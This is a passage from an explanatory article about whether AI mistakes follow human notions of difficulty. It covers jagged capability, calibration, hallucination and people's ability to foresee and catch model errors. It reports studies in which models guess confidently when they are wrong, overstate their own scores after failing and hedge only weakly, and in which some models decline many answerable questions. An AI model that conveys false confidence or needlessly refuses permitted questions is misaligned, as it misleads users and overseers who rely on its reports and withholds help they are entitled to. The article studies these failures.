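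The researchers suggest that developers had been aiming for high overall scores. Benchmarks count easy and hard questions equally, so getting one more graduate physics problem right raises a score as much as fixing a failure in simple addition. The failure in addition harms users much more, because they aren't looking for it.

### What later models find hard

The 2024 study left out models that reason before they answer, and these seem to have closed part of the gap. On the Spanish professional exams, for example, these models got all of the easiest questions right.

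Human difficulty is a less reliable guide to AI errors on less familiar material. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions. The people did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions. On topics where the models' knowledge was weak, the models stayed close to guessing at every level, including beginner. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in a set of word puzzles, while models missed them over 92% of the time. The models had learned these words, but they process text as tokens, which obscure the individual letters.

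Strong models also succeed where people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong. Aya Expanse 32B, a much smaller model, solved only 46.8% of the 57 puzzles for which all three were correct, although it did better on these than on the puzzles people missed.

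Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human and machine difficulty on a much larger scale. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and used a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, to estimate how hard each question is for models:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

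A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, without using human opinion.

How hard the questions were for models had little or no correlation with most of the usual human-based measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for a model differs from what people consider hard. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because many of the "human" measures were things like answer length or the question's school grade, and nobody had counted how many people got each question wrong. The same problem affects *AraLingBench* (2025), an Arabic language test. The median model scored 58% on questions labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54%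 on hard ones, but this may only mean that the labels are poor.

Studies that use people's actual answers find more agreement. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, showed 120 people and eight models the beginnings and endings of short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted better. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% on items it got wrong. The second figure is no better than chance, so the official answer to some of these items may be debatable. The table compares this result with others, but the studies calculated their correlations differently, so small differences mean nothing.

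| Material | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | Length of the answer | −0.28 |
| MATH, advanced school problems | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K, simple word problems | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ARC) | People's success | 0.30 to 0.34 |
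| Spanish professional exams | People's success | 0.40 |
| Explanations of short stories | People's success | 0.67 |

Disagreement among people, used as a stand-in for difficulty, is also a poor predictor of where AI fails. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which analyses how well models grade short answers, found that the questions human graders disagree on are not reliably the ones models grade badly.

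### Do models think longer about hard problems?

People usually take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models write more intermediate text. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people's solving times with the number of tokens models generated on seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to the coloured grids. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between human time and token count averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and reached 0.97 across the seven kinds, according to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

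*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the extra tokens reflect extra work. If they did, changing the number of tokens should change the model's accuracy. When the researchers lengthened, shortened or removed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models reproduce a pattern in the examples they learned from, where harder problems come with longer solutions.

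This objection is mainly about mechanism. Users could still use a copied pattern to predict which problems are hard for the model. The result also depends on the task, since increasing the same model's effort raised its accuracy on the coloured-grid puzzles from 25% to 72%. Hu and Wang found that the correlation with human response times was nearly the same at low, medium and high effort. But on many of their tasks, the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, so this was a weak test.

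Attempts to repeat the finding on new material have mostly succeeded:

- On the short stories, Arthur found correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models, after allowing for the length of the question.
- Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. The correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over decisions with the same combination of slurs.
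- Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no consistent relation. Their task was to match made-up Italian words to meanings, which people do partly by how a word sounds or looks.

Models therefore seem to write more, on average, about many of the problems that slow people down. But effort is not a measure of error, and the two can be related differently in people and models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on the coloured-grid puzzles and compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People who succeeded spent about a quarter longer than people who failed, whereas models' reasoning was longer in failed attempts. Wang suggests that people often give up when they see little chance of success, while models carry on.

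A manager who sees an employee hand in difficult work after five minutes has some reason to worry. With a model, an unusually long attempt is the warning sign. (Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models and not between repeated attempts by one.)

### Agreement within types, disagreement between them

Much of the conflict between these results could come from mixing different types of problem. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, used 100 puzzles of five types: arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku, Minesweeper and placing rooks on a board so that none attacks another. People and models could solve all of them reliably. The researchers measured difficulty for people by the median time they took to answer correctly, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by the median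 number of reasoning tokens in correct answers.

Within a type, people and models largely agreed about which puzzles were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations became negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. An invented example with two types shows how this can happen:

| Puzzle | Time people need | Tokens a model needs |
|---|---|---|
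| Easy arithmetic | 60 seconds | 100 |
| Medium arithmetic | 70 seconds | 200 |
| Hard arithmetic | 80 seconds | 300 |
| Easy maze | 20 seconds | 700 |
| Medium maze | 30 seconds | 800 |
| Hard maze | 40 seconds | 900 |

The three arithmetic puzzles have the same order of difficulty for people and the model, and the correlation is 1. The same is true of the three mazes. But every maze is easier than every arithmetic puzzle for people and harder for the model, so the correlation across all six puzzles is −0.79. In the real study, arithmetic was likewise the hardest type for people and the easiest for all three models, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

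A user who sees a model struggle with one maze can guess fairly well which other mazes will give it trouble. But the user would be wrong to assume that a model that does difficult arithmetic must also be able to solve a simple maze. A similar inference is safe with people. We can trust a mathematician to add because most people acquire skills in roughly the same order.

De Varda's correlation of 0.97 across types is weak evidence of a contradiction because it rests on only seven types, and one unusual type can change such a figure a lot. "Arithmetic" also meant different things in the two studies. De Varda used plain calculations, which are quick for people and models alike. Wang and colleagues used puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, which takes most people some trial and error.

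Pooling may also partly explain the weak correlations on benchmarks, since MMLU-Pro mixes questions from many subjects. It can't explain them all, because the coloured-grid puzzles are a single type and the correlation there was still only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues also measured effort on correct answers, so applying their result to failures is an inference. That inference fits the 2024 study, where errors rose with difficulty within each of the five kinds of task.

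### Jagged capability

An AI system has a jagged capability profile when it performs well on some tasks but fails on others that people would judge similar or easier. The term "jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In a 2023 field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had management consultants do realistic tasks with AI. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

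Gans, an economist, explains why average scores understate this problem. Imagine a model's knowledge as a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can do correctly, and between them it has to guess from its nearest knowledge, so long spans are dangerous. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, and the average span under their feet is

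(2² + 8²) / (2 + 8) = 6.8 metres

The average of 5 metres would therefore mislead a user who can safely cross only spans shorter than 6 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that samples every region of knowledge equally will understate how often users land in the wide gaps.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The user still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones, and Gans concludes that larger models are more reliable on average but just as uneven in relative terms. But in his example every span is now under 6 metres, so this user can cross safely. The unevenness matters only to someone with a stricter limit, such as a hospital. Gans's model is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that knowledge is distributed at random, whereas developers who learn where an AI model fails can put new pylons in the widest gaps.

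#### Where the gaps come from

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) deliberately produced a jagged profile. The 15 puzzle has numbered tiles that slide around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small network of the type behind ChatGPT on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards. The network then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, but failed on a board one move from the solution and even on one that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

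The cause was the training data. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million boards would probably include none. The training data included nearly solved positions only at the end of long solutions. People find a puzzle easy if it takes few steps, but its difficulty for this network depended on how closely it resembled the training examples. Large language models learn from far more varied material, but they may have similar gaps wherever a task is too trivial for people to write about.

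Training can also leave a skill half learned. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks to predict the next step in an artificial game. Each board had five totals, but the next step depended only on the first total and a switch set by earlier boards. After training, a simple test recovered the first total from the networks' internal numbers 97% to 98% of the time, but the other four only 5% to 10% of the time.

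The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the prediction was as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. The networks also tended to misread boards whose first total was close to a cutoff, where a rough idea of the total is not enough. With the exact totals supplied in one format, they misread at most two of 24,435 boards, compared with between 10 and 317 when the same totals were supplied in another format.

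This suggests why the calculus rule could fail to hold for a machine. Someone who learns calculus at school has already practised addition on its own for years. A network that learns only from final answers may learn the parts of addition that those answers usually require, and only approximately. Tsiokos has not tested whether the same happens in larger systems.

### People are jagged too

The contrast in current systems is extreme. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. But in a comparison Anthropic published in November 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

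This contrast somewhat overstates the unevenness. The mathematical breakthroughs are the successes from many attempts, and the problems AI failed to solve get less attention, whereas the index counts every failure. The projects also come from different trades, so few people could complete 41.3% of them to a professional standard, and a mathematician who had proved a major theorem might not complete any.

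Human ability is also uneven, but unlike with AI, other people know the pattern. We can judge roughly from a job title or a degree what someone can do. We expect a good lawyer to notice that a contract is missing its last page, but not to be a good surgeon.

Users may be able to learn which tasks AI does well or badly in the same way. In the puzzle study, much the same puzzles were hard for all three models, which came from different companies, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 across all types. Someone who has learned that models do worse on mazes than on arithmetic can apply this to another company's model, though it may no longer be true after the next update.

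#### Is the jaggedness shrinking?

AI systems are failing less often at tasks that people can do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. It is less clear whether AI ability is becoming more even across tasks, and nobody seems to have measured this directly.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, predicts a model's success on a task, typically in software, from the time a human expert needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). How steeply success falls as tasks get longer is one possible measure of how well human difficulty predicts the model's failures. METR measures the model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and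 METR now warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Suppose a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task. With a horizon of one hour, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. If the horizon grows to 16 hours and the same formula holds, the model completes 98.5% of 15-minute tasks. Its failure rate on them falls from one in five to one in 65, but human difficulty predicts the failures no better than before. A company that gives this model 10,000 such tasks will still get about 150 failures, and it can't use task length to predict which ones will fail because they are all the same length.

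## Do AI systems show doubt when they are out of their depth?

The model's reported confidence might show the company which 150 of its 10,000 tasks went wrong, even though task length cannot. If that confidence were lower for failures than for successes, the company could check only the tasks with low confidence.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten different days. If it rains on seven of them, the forecasts match the outcome. If it rains on only four, the forecaster was too sure of rain. (Ten days are too few to settle the matter, since even a perfect forecaster would see exactly seven rainy days only 27% of the time.)

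A model's confidence helps find errors only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that succeeds on 98.5% of tasks and reports 98.5% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

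### More certain with distance

One common kind of image classifier can become more confident as its input gets less familiar. A classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. With two labels, only the gap between the scores matters:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

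Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks' confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. ReLUs are simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input that keeps moving in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the network's scores for different answers grows roughly in proportion to distance, and a wider gap means higher confidence.

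Networks can be overconfident even on real pictures, which cannot be infinitely far from the training data because brightness has a maximum. A network trained on the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those objects, and still 80% on photographs of house numbers. A person would say that none of the ten labels fits. The network couldn't give that answer, but it could have spread its confidence evenly, at 10% per label.

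Hein and colleagues trained the network to give low confidence on images of random noise, including the variants on which it was most confident. Its average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it stayed at 76% on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object. Those photographs are probably closer to what causes accidents, because anyone would notice a camera that sends noise, while an unfamiliar vehicle in a normal photograph looks like valid input.

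The flaw is specific to one kind of design. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older type of network, which compares each input with stored examples, becomes unsure far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for networks with an extra label meaning "none of these". There is less protection against smaller departures from the training data. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues write that people who have learned a concept reliably recognise inputs that fall outside it, while learning theory offers no general guarantees for out-of-distribution inputs.

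### Why language models guess

The theorem does not apply directly to language models, which read tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They also have a simpler way to show doubt, which is to write "I don't know", but they often don't use it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

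Pre-training is part of the explanation. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model that has rarely seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, about 20% or more of the model's statements about birthdays will be wrong. But these errors don't mean the model is overconfident. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and became less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers.

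Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models for their tendency to guess when unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

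Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the model's confidence that its answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

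If AI systems guess because the usual tests reward it, their guessing follows a human pattern, since students bluff in exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn to admit ignorance mostly outside school, where confident errors have consequences. They show that the usual tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing those tests cause. Human raters who prefer confident replies may be another cause.

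### From evasion to guessing, and partly back

In tests by Zhou and colleagues of models from 2020 to 2023, the earliest GPT-3 models often failed to answer, whereas GPT-4 almost always answered. GPT-4 gave wrong answers to many of the questions the early models had not answered. This change removed little honest doubt, because the early models had mostly avoided questions by producing text that was not an answer, rather than by admitting uncertainty. More worryingly, the later models did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder, so users could not treat an answer as a sign that the model could handle the question.

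Declining was still uncommon in late 2025, even when the instructions asked for it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software to 36 models, without web access. They told the models to answer only if confident. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among all those a model did not get right:

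hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, the joint best result, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22% of questions. The overall score subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

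Models released in 2026 do much better. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, later listed a top score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra. On a revised version of the test, it reports hallucination rates of 4% for two Gemini 4 models. The revision rules out an exact comparison with 2025, but the change is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the guessing is not a fixed property of language models.

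A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier list, 1%, and presumably did this. Larger models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions.

*Know2Guess* (2026) separates useful refusals from needless ones. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did better, declining 94% of the first group and 4% of the second. But it got only 44% of the answerable questions right, so it must have answered many of the others wrongly.

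### Doubt that does not reach the user

A model can also answer and add a warning, such as "I'm not certain". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones unprompted. The discrimination score was only 0.56. If a model hedged at these rates on the company's 10,000 tasks, it would flag 37 of the 150 failures and about 1,090 successes, so the company would have to check more than 1,100 tasks to catch a quarter of the errors.

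The models had particular trouble with questions that left something out. They could have asked what the user meant or stated an assumption. When they attempted an answer, they mentioned the gap or their assumption only 5.7% of the time, and 52% of these answers were wrong.

Confidence ratings are more informative from some models than from others, and those from older models are often useless. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of China's nursing licence exam, asked four models to rate their confidence. They gave high ratings, of 8 or more, to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers.

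Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. In one test, a model guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance for any such guess, which makes the test an unusually clean measure of calibration.

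| | Average stated confidence | True average chance | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 |
| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 |

The reasoning models were close to perfect on average and lowered their confidence when the task got harder. However, they may have seen the life tables in training, and the difficulty of most real tasks is less obvious. For example, nothing in a lawyer's question indicates that the relevant case is missing from the model's training text.

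Some models also have information about their own ignorance that their answers do not reflect. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked small open models about concepts that do not exist. The models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, but invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens can also indicate doubt. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared these probabilities with the confidence that older models, such as GPT-4, stated in their answers. Stated confidence was above 80% for both right and wrong answers. But nearly all the probability was usually on one option when the answer was right, and it was often spread over several when the answer was wrong.

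Token probabilities are harder to use as a sign of doubt once a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the model is almost certain to repeat "C" as its answer, so the probability of that token is high even when the reasoning is weak. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem, and in the three models they checked, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. A company that wants to use internal signals would need to measure them earlier in the reasoning or compare several separate attempts.

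### Do people know when they are failing?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in models. When a guess had to be within one year of the right answer, the models were 34% confident but had a 10% chance of being right. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 81% confident and had a 92% chance. Any judge whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show this pattern, so the similarity is weak evidence that people and models share a psychology. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models responded even less to difficulty than people's does.

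How people and chatbots judge themselves after a bad performance is more telling. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) had both predict their scores in a game, play it without feedback, and then estimate how they had done. One game was to recognise 20 quick sketches. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions with two options each, so guessing would get about 11 right on average. The table shows the averages.

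| | Right | Predicted | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |

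Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet afterwards its estimate of its score rose to more than 14. No group of people in the study recognised so few, so there is no direct human comparison, but it is hard to imagine a person misjudging their score like that.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash says people typically expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then estimate that they got 16. People adjusted only slightly in this direction after the sketches. After the trivia, their estimates moved further from their actual scores, and they thought they had done worse than chance, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their actual scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better than people at telling its right trivia answers from its wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.65 compared with 0.50. The ability to learn from a poor performance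 is therefore not uniquely human, and it already varied a lot between models that were free to use in early 2025.

These people were online volunteers, but the safeguards around professional work depend on experts. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both neuroscientists and models were right more often when they were more confident. The study measured the models' confidence from their internal probabilities, not from what they said. But experts can also be confidently wrong, like the surgical staff who recorded a sponge count as correct when a sponge was still inside the patient.

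### Can training supply the missing doubt?

Language models seem to differ from people mostly in degree. Both are overconfident, especially on hard tasks, and the better models now judge some of their own answers more accurately than volunteers do. Image classifiers come closer to differing in kind, because their confidence can rise as an image looks less like anything in their training data, which does not normally happen with people.

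Training can reduce both problems when developers know what to train for. Penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to decline, and training a classifier on examples of noise lowers its confidence on noise. It is less clear how well this training carries over to other cases. The classifier trained on noise remained just as confident about unfamiliar objects. A language model trained to decline obscure legal questions may still fail to stop halfway through a long contract and warn that it has misunderstood the deal. Nearly all the evidence for better-calibrated models comes from short questions with one correct answer, which are the easiest to score and therefore to train on.

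## Can people foresee and recognise AI mistakes?

When a model gives no sign of doubt, users have to judge for themselves whether it might be wrong. They can predict where it will fail before giving it a task, or check its answer afterwards. Ordinary users are poor at both, although training and forecasting tools help somewhat.

### How people guess what a model can do

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people try a few and generalise from the results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this process with a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f). It represents a person's belief, after seeing how model f answered question x′, that the model will answer another question, x, correctly.

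They measured this function with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. People don't think that knowing about a sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. The changes that did occur were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to distinguish pairs that changed people's beliefs from pairs that didn't with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changes someone's belief about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. For example,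 answering an easy question about colours does little to convince people that a model can answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to revise their view of its chemistry if it gets the easy question wrong.

This would be sensible reasoning about a person, but it relies on difficulty concordance, which models often lack. Llama-2-70B worked out a household's propensity to consume and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of players who swapped positions in a soccer match, but failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

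*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) suggests this may be because models generalise more to similar strings of tokens than to similar meanings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two soccer puzzles were so alike.

### When the better model makes more errors

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. If one model can answer everything that another can, and more besides, it can't get a lower score. In practice, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's accuracy in use as

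accuracy in use = sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. Because h depends on the model, a more capable model can have lower accuracy.

Their example has two models that can both do all arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. After trying both, a user correctly decides that A is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly decides that B can do all mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

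| | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Model B also produces 100 more right answers, so the user isn't necessarily worse off. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user would be better off with A.

The argument shows that this can happen, but the evidence that it does is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's estimated beliefs matched their performance. GPT-4 scored best for a user willing to rely on a model when 50% sure of it, and worst for a user who insists on being 99% sure. In the 99% case, however, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, a difference too small to mean much when each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

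The 99% scores are more interesting for what they have in common. At that threshold, a score is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence in the questions that the model got wrong. People were therefore about 61% or 62% confident in those questions, whichever of the eight models it was. (They had seen only one answer, from a model the survey didn't name, so they had little to go on.)

### Expecting one general intelligence

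People who see more of an AI system's work still misjudge it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, in which 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the AI and human partners' accuracy on each topic, so participants had no good reason to judge them differently.

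Participants who never learned their partner's scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. The others, who learned the real score after every set, adjusted their expectations over the first four to six sets and then changed them fairly little. Even after the last set, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human partners.

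Participants also expected an AI partner's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. When the less accurate AI partners did worse than expected, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had already been underestimating these partners at mathematics and video games. Assuming such a close correlation is especially misleading for a system whose abilities vary sharply between topics. People may have become better at judging AI since early 2023, but the experiment is unusual in comparing AI and human partners directly, and it found that people understood the AI partners less well.

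Specialists can make a related error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers may expect a model that answers like a person to generalise like one.

### Can people spot a wrong answer?

An unforeseen error does little harm if someone catches it in time. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that models had almost no range of easy questions on which they were reliable. The researchers also tested whether people could check the models' answers. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where this was rare. Anagrams are much easier to check than to solve because the checker only has to compare the letters. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions.

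Most of these checkers weren't experts, so some of their failures came from not knowing the subject. They could still have noticed from the answers themselves that something was wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people can learn that way. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table compares how well their estimates and the model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

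| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong AI answer, people would trust the right one more only about 59% of the time. The models had considerably better information about their own errors, but their answers didn't convey it to readers. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

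Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They knew an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. Across these experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or postpone the decision.

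Readers may rely even more on style when the material is harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the cause is uncertain, but the result is consistent with the finding about long explanations.

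Professionals have better ways to check AI output. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up the case. But they still have to decide what to test, which seems hard to teach. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) followed students who used AI for data science programming. Demonstrations and extra time helped them write clearer requests, but they still struggled to judge the output.

#### Are human errors any easier to catch?

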